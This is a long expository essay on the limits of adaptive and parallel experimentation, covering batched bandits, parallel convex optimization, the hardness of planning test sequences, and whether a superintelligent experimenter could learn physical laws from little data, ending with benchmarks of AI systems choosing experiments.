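No other arrangement does better, because the results of k simultaneous comparisons switch from silent to sounding at most once along the dial. Each round therefore has only k + 1 possible outcomes, and r rounds can distinguish at most (k + 1)^r thresholds. This makes k copies of the apparatus log2(k + 1) times as fast as one, so doubling the speed requires roughly squaring the number of copies.

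The best plan depends on how many extra tests it is worth running to save a day. If saving a day is worth 10 extra tests, the five-round plan is the best in the table. Even if it is worth 1,000, three rounds are better than two.

An experimenter who can ask any yes/no question does not face this trade-off, because she can ask for all 20 binary digits on the first day.

*Sharp Two-Round Adaptivity and Round Hierarchies for Semantic Regular Expressions* (2026) proves a similar law for following a path through a branching tree, where testing a junction shows which way to turn. Finding the next b turns in one round requires testing every junction the path might reach, which takes 2^b − 1 tests. With at most B tests per round, following a path of t junctions takes at least about t/log2(B + 1) rounds.

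### Interventions in batches

Finding the source in a line of causal variables is also a search along a line. With 1,023 variables and one variable set per intervention, adaptive search took at most nine interventions and a fixed plan took 511. In two rounds, 44 are enough. In the first round, the experimenter randomizes 22 evenly spaced variables to find which stretch contains the source. In the second, she randomizes every second variable in that stretch. With three rounds she needs 21 interventions, seven in each.

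Choo and Shiragur (2023), in *Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery*, prove that identifying a line of n variables in r rounds takes on the order of r × n^(1/r) interventions, for r up to about log n. With fewer interventions, the first rounds would leave a long stretch untouched, and the source could be anywhere in it. For general graphs, their method needs at most about r × n^(1/r) times as many interventions as verifying an expert's proposed graph. No method can improve on this factor in general, as the line example shows. However, verification may be too demanding a standard when rounds are few, since nobody knows the smallest possible number of interventions for each r between the two extremes.

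### When a few rounds are nearly enough

In some problems, running experiments in a few rounds works almost as well as choosing each experiment based on all earlier results, without requiring many more experiments. Examples include two-stage group testing, few-round sparse recovery, and clinical trials. Clinical trials already run in batches because doctors cannot wait for each patient's outcome before treating the next.

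*Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) studies how to assign two treatments to T patients in M batches while keeping regret low. Regret here is the total benefit lost by giving patients the worse treatment. The method gives both treatments equally often until one is clearly better, then uses only that one. If neither is clearly better when the last batch begins, everyone in that batch gets the treatment that is ahead, a step the paper calls "go for broke".

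The size of each batch strongly affects the total loss. Suppose a million patients are treated in two batches, and the treatments differ by at most 1 unit per patient. A first batch of 10,000 patients loses at most about 10,000 units. If the results don't show which treatment is better, the treatments probably differ by no more than about 1/√10,000, or 0.01 units, per patient, so choosing the wrong one for the remaining 990,000 patients loses up to about 9,900 more. A larger first batch would increase the first loss, and a smaller one would increase the second.

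With more batches, the first can be shorter. Each later batch can be much longer than the one before, because any difference between treatments that is still undetected must be small. With M batches and T patients, the worst-case regret is about T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))). The table applies this formula to a million patients, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Batches | Worst-case regret |
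|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| One per patient | 1,000 |

About log log T batches are therefore enough to do nearly as well as a fully adaptive experiment. When T is a million, log2 log2 T is only about 4.3. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extends this result to any number of treatments and proves that letting the experimenter choose the length of each batch as she goes helps little.

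Batching adds relatively little to the worst-case loss because the worst case involves treatments that are hard to tell apart, on which even a fully adaptive experimenter loses a lot. If one treatment is clearly better, full adaptivity keeps the loss down to a multiple of log T, but using only M batches can multiply that loss by about T^(1/M). With a million patients, this factor is 1,000 for two batches and 10 for six. Gao and colleagues show that about log T batches are enough to avoid this increase, and that nearly as many are necessary.

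The best treatment may also depend on the patient. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) finds that, in this case, batching unavoidably worsens statistical performance only when the number of batches is below a threshold that again grows as log log T.

If the experimenter only wants to identify the best of n options, she needs even fewer rounds. Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity*, assume that she knows a lower bound Δ on the lead of the best option. In r rounds she then needs on the order of

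(n/Δ²) × (log log … log n + log(1/δ))

trials, where the first term takes the logarithm r times. With 65,536 options, that term is 16 for one round, 4 for two, 2 for three and 1 for four. The number of rounds needed to bring it down to 1 is called log* n. It is at most 5 for any n with fewer than 19,729 digits.

Agarwal and colleagues' method discards a larger share of the remaining options in each round. A two-round plan for 65,536 options tries each of them a few times and keeps roughly the best 4,096. Because only a sixteenth of the options are left, the second round could try each one 16 times as often without using more trials than the first. The usual method discards half of the options in each round and needs about 16 rounds. However, Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee matches only the worst-case number of trials. Some methods use fewer trials when most options are clearly bad, but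 the ones they list take at least on the order of log n rounds for n options.

When the options are related, choosing each experiment based on earlier results may save few experiments. *On the Power of Adaptivity for ε-Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2026) describes sets of options, each represented by a list of features, for which even full adaptivity reduces the number of experiments by only a logarithmic factor.

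### When parallel experiments hardly help

An experimenter can minimize a convex function of d quantities by *gradient descent*, repeatedly measuring the slope at the current setting and taking a step downhill. If the settings form a ball of radius 1 and the slope is never steeper than 1, gradient descent comes within ε of the minimum value in about 1/ε² steps, regardless of d. For ε = 0.1, this is about 100 steps.

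Measuring the slope at many settings at once barely shortens this chain when d is large. Nemirovski first proved such a result in 1994, for a cube of settings. Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, independently found a similar construction for a ball of settings. They allow polynomially many measurements per round, such as d² or d^10, and show that no method can improve on gradient descent's rate in roughly the first d^(1/3) rounds. Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*, extend the range to about √d rounds, which is about 1,000 rounds for a million quantities, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

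The proof hides N directions, v1 to vN, each at right angles to the others. The value of the function at a setting x is the largest of the N numbers

v1·x − γ, v2·x − 2γ, …, vN·x − Nγ,

where v·x measures how far x points along v. To get close to the minimum, the experimenter must move against all N directions, so she has to find them all. But a setting chosen without knowing a direction is almost always nearly at right angles to it. In a million dimensions, the largest overlap among a million such settings is typically about 0.005, and among a trillion it is about 0.007. If γ is somewhat larger than that, the penalties ensure that the first unknown direction outweighs all the later ones. Each round therefore reveals at most one new direction, however the experimenter chooses her batch. Reaching an overlap of 0.1 by luck would take a batch whose size has more than 2,000 digits.

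The penalties limit how many directions fit, because if there were too many directions, the last ones would hardly affect the minimum. Bubeck and colleagues get from d^(1/3) to √d by adding a second function that hides the directions except near the centre of the ball, where smaller penalties are enough.

Parallel measurements do help beyond √d rounds. Bubeck and colleagues give a method that takes about d^(1/3)/ε^(2/3) rounds, which they conjecture is the best possible. For a million quantities and an error of 1%, this is about 2,200 rounds, compared with 10,000 for gradient descent. But their bound on the total number of measurements is about 20 trillion in this case, again ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

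These results require many dimensions. With one quantity, measuring k slopes per round divides the range by k + 1, as on the dial. With any fixed number of quantities, a constant number of rounds can be enough to find a point where the slope is nearly zero, using close to the fewest possible measurements, according to work cited in *The Query Complexity of Local Search in Rounds on General Graphs* (2026).

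Diffusion models, the AI systems behind many image generators, start from random noise and remove it in steps. Each step uses a learned function called the *score*, which points towards more probable data. Engineers have tried to speed this up by evaluating many steps at once. Kou and Wang (2026) prove in *Lower Bounds for Parallel Diffusion Sampling* that for some smooth distributions in d dimensions, any such method needs at least about d^(1/3) rounds, even with polynomially many evaluations per round. For certain boxes that are far longer in some directions than in others, on the order of d rounds are necessary and sufficient.

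Kou and Wang's proof divides the dimensions into blocks and hides a random set of points in each. The score gives useful information about a block only if the query looks like a genuine noisy sample in every earlier block. Such samples nearly always pass these checks, so the score is accurate on average, but queries from an experimenter who does not yet know the earlier blocks almost never pass. Kou and Wang trace this strategy to 1985 work on parallel search by Karp, Upfal and Wigderson.

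### Choosing a good set

Suppose an engineer wants to place 1,000 leak detectors among a million possible sites in a water network, and can simulate how well any set of sites would work. A detector adds less when others are already nearby. A function with diminishing returns like this is called *submodular*. The standard *greedy* method adds one site at a time, always choosing the one that most improves the current set. It achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value, but takes 1,000 rounds.

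Balkanski and Singer, in *The Adaptive Complexity of Maximizing a Submodular Function*, showed that about log n rounds are enough to get close to a third of the best value from n sites. In each round, their method does the following:

1. Simulate many random sets of the remaining sites.
2. If these sets are valuable on average, add the best one to the final selection.
3. Otherwise, discard every site that adds little on average to a random set.

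Each discarding round removes a fixed share of the sites, because if most sites added a lot, the random sets would have been valuable. For a million sites, log2 n is about 20. *A Polynomial Lower Bound on Adaptive Complexity of Submodular Maximization* (Li, Liu and Vondrák, 2020) reports that later methods reach nearly 63% in a number of rounds that still grows only as log n.

Balkanski and Singer also prove that no method can guarantee even 1/log n of the best value in fewer than about log n / log log n rounds. The sites in their proof form hidden layers, each much smaller than the one before. A batch chosen before the current layer is known contains too few sites from the deeper layers to reveal anything about them.

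The number of rounds also depends on how close to 63% the engineer wants to get. Li and colleagues let the layers shrink more slowly, so that more of them fit. A random set then contains many sites from the deeper layers, but neighbouring layers affect the function's value in the same way until the engineer has identified the first of them. For a shortfall of ε below 63%, she needs at least on the order of 1/ε rounds, as long as ε is above about 1/log n. For smaller shortfalls, the bound grows more slowly, as (log n)^(2/3)/ε^(1/3).

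### Telling the cases apart

A batch can generally replace a sequence if the experimenter can run enough experiments at once to include a good next one for every possible result of the current one. This is possible in a clinical trial, because the next experiment is always more trials of the same treatments, and the only waste is on treatments that the results would have ruled out. On the dial, preparing for the next b steps of binary search takes 2^b − 1 tests, so a batch can replace a few steps but not many. In convex optimization with a million quantities, the next useful setting could lie in far too many directions for any batch to cover.

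This is only a rule of thumb, because it depends on the method she has in mind. The greedy method appears to need 1,000 rounds to place 1,000 detectors, since the best next site depends on all the earlier choices, but choosing random sets of sites reduces the number of rounds to a multiple of log n. A long chain of steps in the best known method is therefore weak evidence that the problem requires one. To show that it does, we need a proof like the ones that use hidden directions or layers.

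Randomization can also reduce the number of rounds needed. One example is sorting n items into unknown groups by asking whether two items belong together. *Randomized Algorithms for Learning Partitions with Near Optimal Query Complexity* (2026) gives randomized methods that need only a constant number of rounds. Any deterministic method that uses a similarly small number of questions needs at least on the order of log n / log log n rounds.

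The lower bounds describe the hardest systems in a class, and a real system may have structure that the proofs exclude. For example, if a convex function is a sum of many separate terms, the experimenter can measure the terms at the same time, which shortens each step even if the number of steps stays the same. Kou and Wang's bound likewise assumes only that the scores are accurate on average, while the parallel samplers with proven guarantees assume more, such as a limit on how sharply the scores change from point to point.

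## Can the best sequence of experiments be computed?

The bounds so far cover only the number of experiments, not the time it takes to choose them. An experimenter who knows what every hypothesis predicts could in principle compute the best plan before running any experiments, but this calculation can be enormous.

Computer scientists call finding the best sequence of experiments the *decision-tree problem*. The experimenter has a list of N hypotheses, a probability for each, and a list of tests whose results she can predict under every hypothesis. She wants a plan that uses each result to choose the next test and always identifies the true hypothesis with as few tests as possible, on average or in the worst case. Li, Liang and Mussmann (2019), in *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation*, point out that active learning with finitely many hypotheses and no errors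 is exactly this problem.

*Greedy selection*, or generalized binary search, chooses the test that splits the remaining probability most evenly. It does not always minimize the average number of tests. Suppose a machine has one of five faults. Fault A has a probability of 40% and the others 15% each, and a mechanic can test whether the fault is in any group she chooses. The most even first test groups A with one other fault, for a split of 55% to 45%. Continuing this way takes 2.3 tests on average. If she first tests for A alone, the split is less even, but she can then divide the other four faults into equal pairs. This plan takes one test 40% of the time and three otherwise, for an average of 2.2, which is the minimum.

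### Why the best plan is hard to find

With few hypotheses, a computer can find the best plan exactly. It works out the best plan for every pair of hypotheses, then for every set of three, and so on up to the full list. The number of subsets grows from about a million for 20 hypotheses to about 10^30 for 100, so this method is impractical for long lists.

Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that the problem is *NP-hard*. If a computer could solve it in polynomial time, then every problem whose solutions are quick to check could also be solved in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. The question is still open, according to theorist Lance Fortnow's post *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity.

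Even a nearly optimal plan can be hard to find. Suppose 99% of machines are fine and the rest have one of 62 equally likely faults. To confirm that a machine is fine, the mechanic needs a set of tests that together would detect every fault. Choosing the fewest such tests is an NP-hard problem called *set cover*.

Suppose two of the tests detect 31 faults each and together cover all 62. Five other tests detect 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 faults, with no overlap among the five. Half of the faults each one detects come from each group of 31. There are also tests for single faults, which the mechanic needs only for the few faulty machines. Greedy selection starts with the test for 32 faults. Each of the original two tests would then detect only 15 new faults, so it chooses the test for 16 next, and the same thing happens at each later step. It runs five tests on every healthy machine, although two are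 enough. With 2,046 faults arranged in the same way, it runs ten tests instead of two.

No fast rule avoids all such traps unless P = NP, though a cleverer rule would avoid this one. Li and colleagues cite a proof that when the hypotheses have unequal probabilities, it is NP-hard to guarantee an average number of tests within a factor smaller than order log N of the minimum. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, prove a similar result for the worst-case number of tests by translating set cover into a problem of choosing experiments.

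### How far greedy selection can fall behind

Greedy selection comes within the same logarithmic factor of the best plan, by an argument that goes back to Dasgupta's 2004 work. Suppose the best plan identifies the true hypothesis among N candidates with at most m tests.

1. Imagine that every test in this plan gives the result that most of the N hypotheses predict. Only one hypothesis is left at the end, so the m tests have ruled out the other N − 1.
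2. At least one of these tests must therefore rule out at least (N − 1)/m hypotheses, even when it gives the more expected result.
3. Greedy selection picks a test at least as good as that one.
4. The best plan also works for whatever hypotheses remain, so the same reasoning applies again. Each greedy test removes at least a fraction 1/m of the surplus hypotheses, and after about m ln N tests none are left.

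With 2^20 hypotheses and a best plan of 30 tests, greedy selection needs at most 416.

Golovin and Krause's *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) extends this kind of guarantee to many other problems. Adaptive submodularity is a version of the leak detectors' diminishing returns for problems in which each choice can depend on earlier results. The definition uses a measure of progress, such as the total probability of the hypotheses ruled out. A problem is adaptive submodular if the average progress each test would make, given the results so far, can never rise as more results come in.

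Error-free identification has this property. A test that splits the remaining probability into parts a and b rules out 2ab/(a + b) on average. If both parts are 50%, the test rules out an average of 50 percentage points. If earlier results have reduced one part to 10% and left the other at 50%, it rules out only about 17. For a given total, an even split gives the largest value, so greedy selection prefers even splits.

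When a problem is adaptive submodular and no test is expected to set the experimenter back, L greedy tests make at least 1 − e^(−L/k) of the average progress of the best plan with k tests. That is at least 63% with the same number of tests and 95% with three times as many. Adaptive submodularity also reduces computing time, because a test's value cannot rise, so its last calculated value is an upper limit. The experimenter can first recalculate the test with the highest old value. If its new value still exceeds the old values of all the others, she can choose it without recalculating them.

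The property can fail if she wants to know only one fact about the system. Suppose she needs to find out whether two switches are in the same position, and each is equally likely to be on or off. She has to look at both, because one switch alone gives no information about the answer. If she always picked the test most informative about the answer, she would pick any test that gave even weak evidence before she looked at either switch.

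### Equally likely hypotheses

Greedy selection did badly on the machine with 62 faults because one hypothesis was far more likely than the rest. If all hypotheses are equally likely, the known hardness results are much weaker. According to Li and colleagues, it is NP-hard to guarantee that the average number of experiments is within a fixed factor of the minimum if that factor is below 4, but nobody has proved this for larger factors.

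They also prove a better guarantee for greedy selection. If the best plan takes C yes/no tests on average, greedy selection takes at most

6 log2 N / log2 C

times as many. For C = √N, the factor is 12 however large N is. For the shortest possible plans, where C is about log2 N, the factor can still grow, but more slowly than log N. This confirms a conjecture that Kosaraju, Przytycka and Borgstrom made in 1999. Li and colleagues also construct problems on which greedy selection really is this much worse, up to a constant factor.

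Their proof divides the greedy tests into two kinds. Some split the hypotheses fairly evenly. Each of these provides a lot of information, and the experimenter needs only log2 N bits in total, so there cannot be many of them. The others remove a few hypotheses at a time from a large group. This resembles a version of set cover that aims to cover each item as early as possible on average, and greedy selection is known to be within a factor of 4 of the best solution to that problem.

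More computing time can give a better guarantee. For N hypotheses and any α between 0 and 1, Li and colleagues find a plan within a factor of about 9/α of the best in roughly 2^(N^α) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Their method first computes the greedy plan. If that plan is long, the best plan must be fairly long too, so the greedy plan is good enough. If it is short, the method searches exhaustively for the best opening tests, which leave only a small share of the hypotheses unresolved, and then repeats the procedure on those. With α = ½, the factor is 18, but for 10,000 hypotheses N^α is 100, so the search takes more than 2^100 steps.

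### Choosing tests when no hypothesis is exactly right

In the agnostic setting, greedy selection can discard the best hypothesis after a single contradiction. Its choices are also predictable, so a system's faults could lie at the inputs that greedy selection tests. Price and Zhou's method avoids both problems. It multiplies the weight of a contradicted hypothesis by 0.82 instead of discarding it, and it picks each input at random from a set of informative ones.

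Another problem arises when most of the weight is on the wrong hypotheses. Suppose the first of three hypotheses has 90% of the weight, the second has nearly all the rest, and the third, which is the best, has one millionth. The learner tests inputs on which the first two disagree. The first may fit better than the third on those inputs, so the best hypothesis can lose weight. Price and Zhou's method therefore halves the weight of any dense cluster of similar hypotheses when it chooses the next test, and adds the hypothesis at the cluster's centre to a shortlist. At the end, it compares the shortlisted hypotheses directly.

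For a fixed failure probability, the method needs at most order log N times as many tests as the best possible method would need on a slightly harder version of the problem. This guarantee holds only if the permitted excess error ε is at least a constant multiple of ν, the lowest error of any hypothesis in the class. In that range, the agnostic lower bound does not rule out an exponential saving. The proof requires ε to be at least 27,000 times ν, so the guarantee is meaningless unless ν is below 0.004%.

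The advantage over disagreement-based methods can be exponential even without errors. Suppose a pool contains 2^20 exact guesses about the dial, such as "is t exactly 500?", and 20 questions about the binary digits of t. The hypotheses disagree about all of these questions, so a method like CAL chooses among them almost at random and needs on the order of N/log N questions, or about 52,000. Price and Zhou's method favors the digit questions, which are more informative, and needs only on the order of 20. Its guarantee assumes that the learner knows the distribution of inputs and can test any of them, and how well the method works with a limited pool is an open question.

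### The refuted hypothesis

Li and colleagues also conclude that for equally likely hypotheses, it is not NP-hard to come within a factor that grows with N, however slowly. This conclusion depends on the difficulty of *3-SAT*, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n on/off variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them. If achieving such a factor were NP-hard, a computer could translate 3-SAT into a decision-tree problem and apply Li and colleagues' algorithm, letting α shrink slowly as N grows. This would solve 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. They assume the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which implies that 3-SAT cannot be solved that quickly.

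In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted that hypothesis. In its usual form, it states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a Claude model found the core of its algorithm with no human input. Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, it is 2 to a power of order

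n log log n / √(log n).

Li and colleagues' conclusion still holds because their proof relies on a much weaker assumption, that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps. They also called this assumption the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but the new algorithms do not refute it. For a million variables, the expression above is about 970,000, ignoring constants, while n^0.1 is about 4. Fortnow writes that OpenAI's result does not come close to 2^(n^o(1)) steps.

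The other hardness results in this section do not use the refuted hypothesis. The NP-hardness proofs show that a fast planning method would imply P = NP, and this implication holds whatever the exact difficulty of 3-SAT.

The refutation does not make experiments easier to plan in practice either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer can store. The refutation also does not speed up NP problems in general. Fortnow's example is the travelling-salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

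### What more computing power could save

For error-free identification, unlimited computing power can reduce the worst-case number of tests by at most a factor of about ln N compared with greedy selection. This bound follows from the argument about greedy selection, and for a million hypotheses it is about 14.

But greedy selection can require a lot of computing. To find the most even split, the experimenter has to know how many of the remaining hypotheses predict each result. If a hypothesis consists of the positions of 100 hidden switches, there are 2^100 hypotheses, too many to list. The running time of Price and Zhou's algorithm also grows polynomially with the number of hypotheses. They think this is hard to avoid in general, because a method that skips most hypotheses might miss the most informative inputs. When the hypotheses have a simple structure, as on the dial, a shortcut makes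 the calculation easy.

Planning can reduce the number of steps far more when some actions are useful only because they make later tests possible. Suppose an experimenter at the dial can guess the exact value of t without any setup. She also has an instrument that reads the 20 binary digits of t one at a time, but switching it on takes a step and reveals nothing about t. With greedy selection she always guesses, because each guess rules out at least one hypothesis, and she may need 1,048,575 guesses. She would switch on the instrument if she planned two steps ahead, and would then finish in 21 steps.

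If the instrument needs ten preparatory steps, each chosen from 20 possible actions, there are about ten trillion sequences. An experimenter who knows how the instrument works can search through them by calculation. If she doesn't, she may have to try them one by one on the instrument, as with a combination lock, and computing power cannot replace those trials.

The general problem is to plan in an environment whose rules are known but whose state is partly hidden. The decision-tree problem is the special case in which the hidden state is the true hypothesis and never changes, so the general problem is at least as hard. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that when actions can change the state, finding the best plan for a limited number of steps is *PSPACE-hard*. This means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. Their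 result does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and such planning might remain intractable even if P = NP.

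## What do the bounds say about a superintelligent experimenter?

A superintelligent experimenter would face the same lower bounds as everyone else, but those bounds might lie far below the amount of data people use. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues this in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008), in which a civilization of geniuses works out the physics of another universe from a few grids of about four million bits each. Yudkowsky accepts the counting bound, writing that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, but thinks it is a mistake to assume that a limit must be close to human performance because it exists.

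The story's best-known claim is that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame, though perhaps not as the leading theory. The computational physicist who blogs as titotal replies that no amount of intelligence could get general relativity from those frames, because rival theories predict the same pictures.

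### Three frames of a falling apple

Three small webcam frames of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contain about 22 million bits. If every candidate law could be written in 1,000 bits, 1,000 relevant bits would be enough to choose among them.

However, few of these bits may be relevant to the question, as with the photographs of the alarm. The number of frames needed depends on the KL divergence between the rival theories at the camera's resolution.

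Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second and measures each position with a random error of about 1 mm. As with the two coins, it takes at least 2.65 units of evidence to choose between two explanations with a 5% chance of choosing wrongly. If their predictions differ by s millimetres, one reading adds s²/2 units. The table applies this calculation to four pairs of explanations.

| Rival explanations | Difference in their predictions | Readings needed, at least |
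|---|---|---|
| The apple falls at a steady speed, or accelerates | 11 mm over three frames | 3 |
| A constant force pushes it down, or Earth's pull weakens with height | 52 nanometres after a 1-metre fall | 2 billion |
| Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other, or do not | 2.7 nanometres after 10 seconds | 740 billion |
| Newton's law holds, or general relativity | at most about 1 nanometre after a 1-metre fall | 5 trillion |

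Three frames are therefore enough to detect that the apple accelerates, but far too few to determine why. The estimate by titotal of the two apples' movement is about a tenth as large, which would make the task even harder.

These minimums assume that nothing else disturbs the apples. According to titotal, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of about 0.02 newtons, which is billions of times stronger than the gravitational attraction between the two apples. If the apples also changed the airflow in a way that pushed them slightly together, no number of videos would separate that push from gravity. In the 18th century, Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects using a 160 kg ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

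Yudkowsky and titotal disagree partly because they interpret Yudkowsky's claim differently. A reasoner that considers every possible law could list general relativity before seeing any frames, so the claim is easy to satisfy if it only means that the theory is on the list. But titotal takes it to mean that the theory would become fairly probable, which the frames cannot achieve. Suppose general relativity takes 100 more bits to write down than Newton's law, and the reasoner halves a theory's starting probability for each extra bit. The starting odds are then 2^100 to 1 in favor of Newton's law, and three frames leave them almost unchanged.

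The table counts only the positions of the apples, and other details in a frame could carry more information; titotal accepts that stars in the background might help. But the apple and grass pictures in titotal's post were generated by computer programs that contain neither theory of gravity, so a reasoner that confidently deduced general relativity from the pictures would be wrong about what produced them.

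### Guarantees for an ideal reasoner

Yudkowsky's standard of comparison is *Solomonoff induction*, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It considers every rule that a computer program could follow to produce the data, and gives shorter programs a higher starting probability. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states its main guarantee. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for the true rule. At each step, the error is the difference between the probability the method gives the next symbol and the true probability. The expected squared errors, added up over an endless sequence, total less than

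K ln 2 + a constant.

The constant depends on the programming language. The proof uses the fact that the method starts by giving the true rule a probability of about 2^−K, so it gives any data at least about 2^−K times the probability that the true rule does. The evidence favouring the true rule over the method is therefore at most about K ln 2 on average. Each squared error adds, on average, at least its own size to that evidence, so the expected total of the squared errors has the same limit.

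If the true rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and involves no randomness, Solomonoff prediction assigns the correct next symbol a probability below 1/2 at most 1,386 times, ignoring the constant. This supports Yudkowsky's view that an ideal reasoner could learn simple laws from little data. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls the bound the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences with simple rules.

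The guarantee does not limit when the errors occur. If a system behaves in one way for a million steps and then changes, the method may make most of its errors after the change. It also may never identify the true law, because it cannot distinguish between rules that make the same predictions. The theorem covers a reasoner that only observes, so it does not help choose which experiments to run. No computer can carry out the method exactly.

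Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study predictors that only approximate the ideal method. If such a predictor's average loss over the whole sequence is within η bits of the ideal method's, its total squared error on a particular system can still be of order K + η × 2^K. With K = 40 and η = 0.001, the second term is about a billion. However, the approximation adds only an error of order η when averaged over all systems, weighted by their starting probabilities. A predictor can do very badly after a rare opening sequence with little effect on its average, but some systems always produce that opening. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks but poorly in unusual situations.

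A reasoner that has to act faces a harder problem. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner who knows only that her environment is one of N candidates, each of which may follow any rules at all. They count the steps at which her strategy falls short of the best one by more than ε. Leaving out logarithmic factors, their method keeps this number to order

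N / (ε²(1 − γ)³),

where 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to her. The method looks for a strategy about which two surviving candidates strongly disagree, follows it for a while, and compares the reward with their predictions. It discards a candidate whose predictions keep failing. When the remaining candidates nearly agree, it acts on any of them.

The count grows with N, whereas Solomonoff's bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the true rule's starting probability. This is because a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, but a learner sees only the results of the actions it takes. If the candidates differ only in which of N actions is slightly better, the learner has to try the actions one by one. Lattimore and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in general, and that there is no finite bound for the class of all computable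 environments.

Many classes of environments are much easier. If an environment has a limited number of states, the number of candidate environments grows exponentially with the number of states, but the number of steps needed does not, because one observation can rule out many candidates. Lattimore and colleagues point out that their method can take arbitrarily long to compute. Their count of steps also doesn't include the effects of permanent damage, such as a jammed lock.

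### A trillion candidate laws

Suppose exactly one of 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) candidate laws is true. The number of yes/no tests needed to find it depends on the tests and on what the experimenter already knows.

| Tests and prior knowledge | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Error-free, always splitting the remaining laws in half | 40 |
| The same tests, but with 10% of results wrong | about 75 |
| Error-free and evenly splitting, with a prior that gives the true law one chance in 1,000 | about 10 |
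| Error-free, but she can predict each result with 99% confidence | about 500 |
| Error-free, but each test checks only one law | up to 2^40 − 1 |

The second row leaves out the few extra tests needed for confirmation. The task in the last row is like opening a trillion closed boxes, so even a superintelligence that ran a thousand tests a second might need 35 years.

Prior knowledge can make most of the tests unnecessary, but only if it is right. A prior can give a probability of 1 in 1,000 to at most 1,000 laws, so favoring some laws leaves less probability for the others. An experimenter whose prior gives the true law a probability of only 1 in 2^60 needs about 60 tests that each split the remaining probability evenly, more than she would have needed had she started with no preference among the laws.

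The number of tests saved by choosing them better depends on how informative the current tests are. If scientists get 0.1 bits from each test on average, they need about 400 tests, and a perfect experimenter could manage with 40. If they already get 0.9 bits, they need about 44, so a perfect experimenter would save only about four.

### What intelligence can and cannot change

An experimenter can use intelligence to reduce the number of tests, or the time they take, in several ways.

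| What she improves | Effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | fewer bits left to find | making some laws more likely makes others less likely |
| Choice of tests | more information per result | at most 1 bit per yes/no result |
| Analysis | no information wasted | cannot add information to the results |
| Instruments | more bits or less noise per result | she has to build and calibrate them first |
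| Parallel tests | less waiting | often more tests, and some searches still need many rounds |

The benefit of better planning is limited too. With 2^40 candidate laws and error-free tests, better planning can reduce the worst-case number of tests by a factor of at most about 28 compared with greedy selection.

If the instruments and the system stay the same, intelligence cannot reduce the noise in each result, make the system respond faster, or separate laws that predict the same results. Particle physics illustrates the last of these limits. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that physicists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

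### How well AI systems choose experiments

Researchers have begun to measure how informative AI systems' questions are. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) used a version of the game Battleship in which players can ask questions about the hidden ships. The researchers translated each question into a program and ran it on many possible boards to find how many bits the answer would provide on average. 14.6% of GPT-4o's questions and 18.5% of Llama 4 Scout's could provide no information. When a language model proposed several questions and a Bayesian calculation picked the best, the average information per question reached up to 94.2% of the theoretical maximum.

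*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) reports a similar improvement for a shopping assistant that must work out which product a customer wants. Training a model to ask better questions on its own seems to be harder. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained language models to imitate a Bayesian questioner, but the skill did not carry over well to tasks they had not been trained on.

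In simulated science, choosing experiments better reduces the number needed by a constant factor. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) describes a system that picks experiments to separate competing hypotheses about physical laws, chemical reactions and gene networks. To match its results, the best rival methods for choosing experiments needed 2.3 to 4.6 times as many experiments, and language models working without such a method needed 5 to 14 times as many.

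*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested how well models choose experiments to identify the mechanism of a chemical reaction. After five rounds, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had identified more mechanisms than either of two standard methods, Bayesian optimization and spreading experiments evenly. GPT-5.4 did about as well as spreading them evenly. Stronger models have since come out, so these rankings will soon be out of date.

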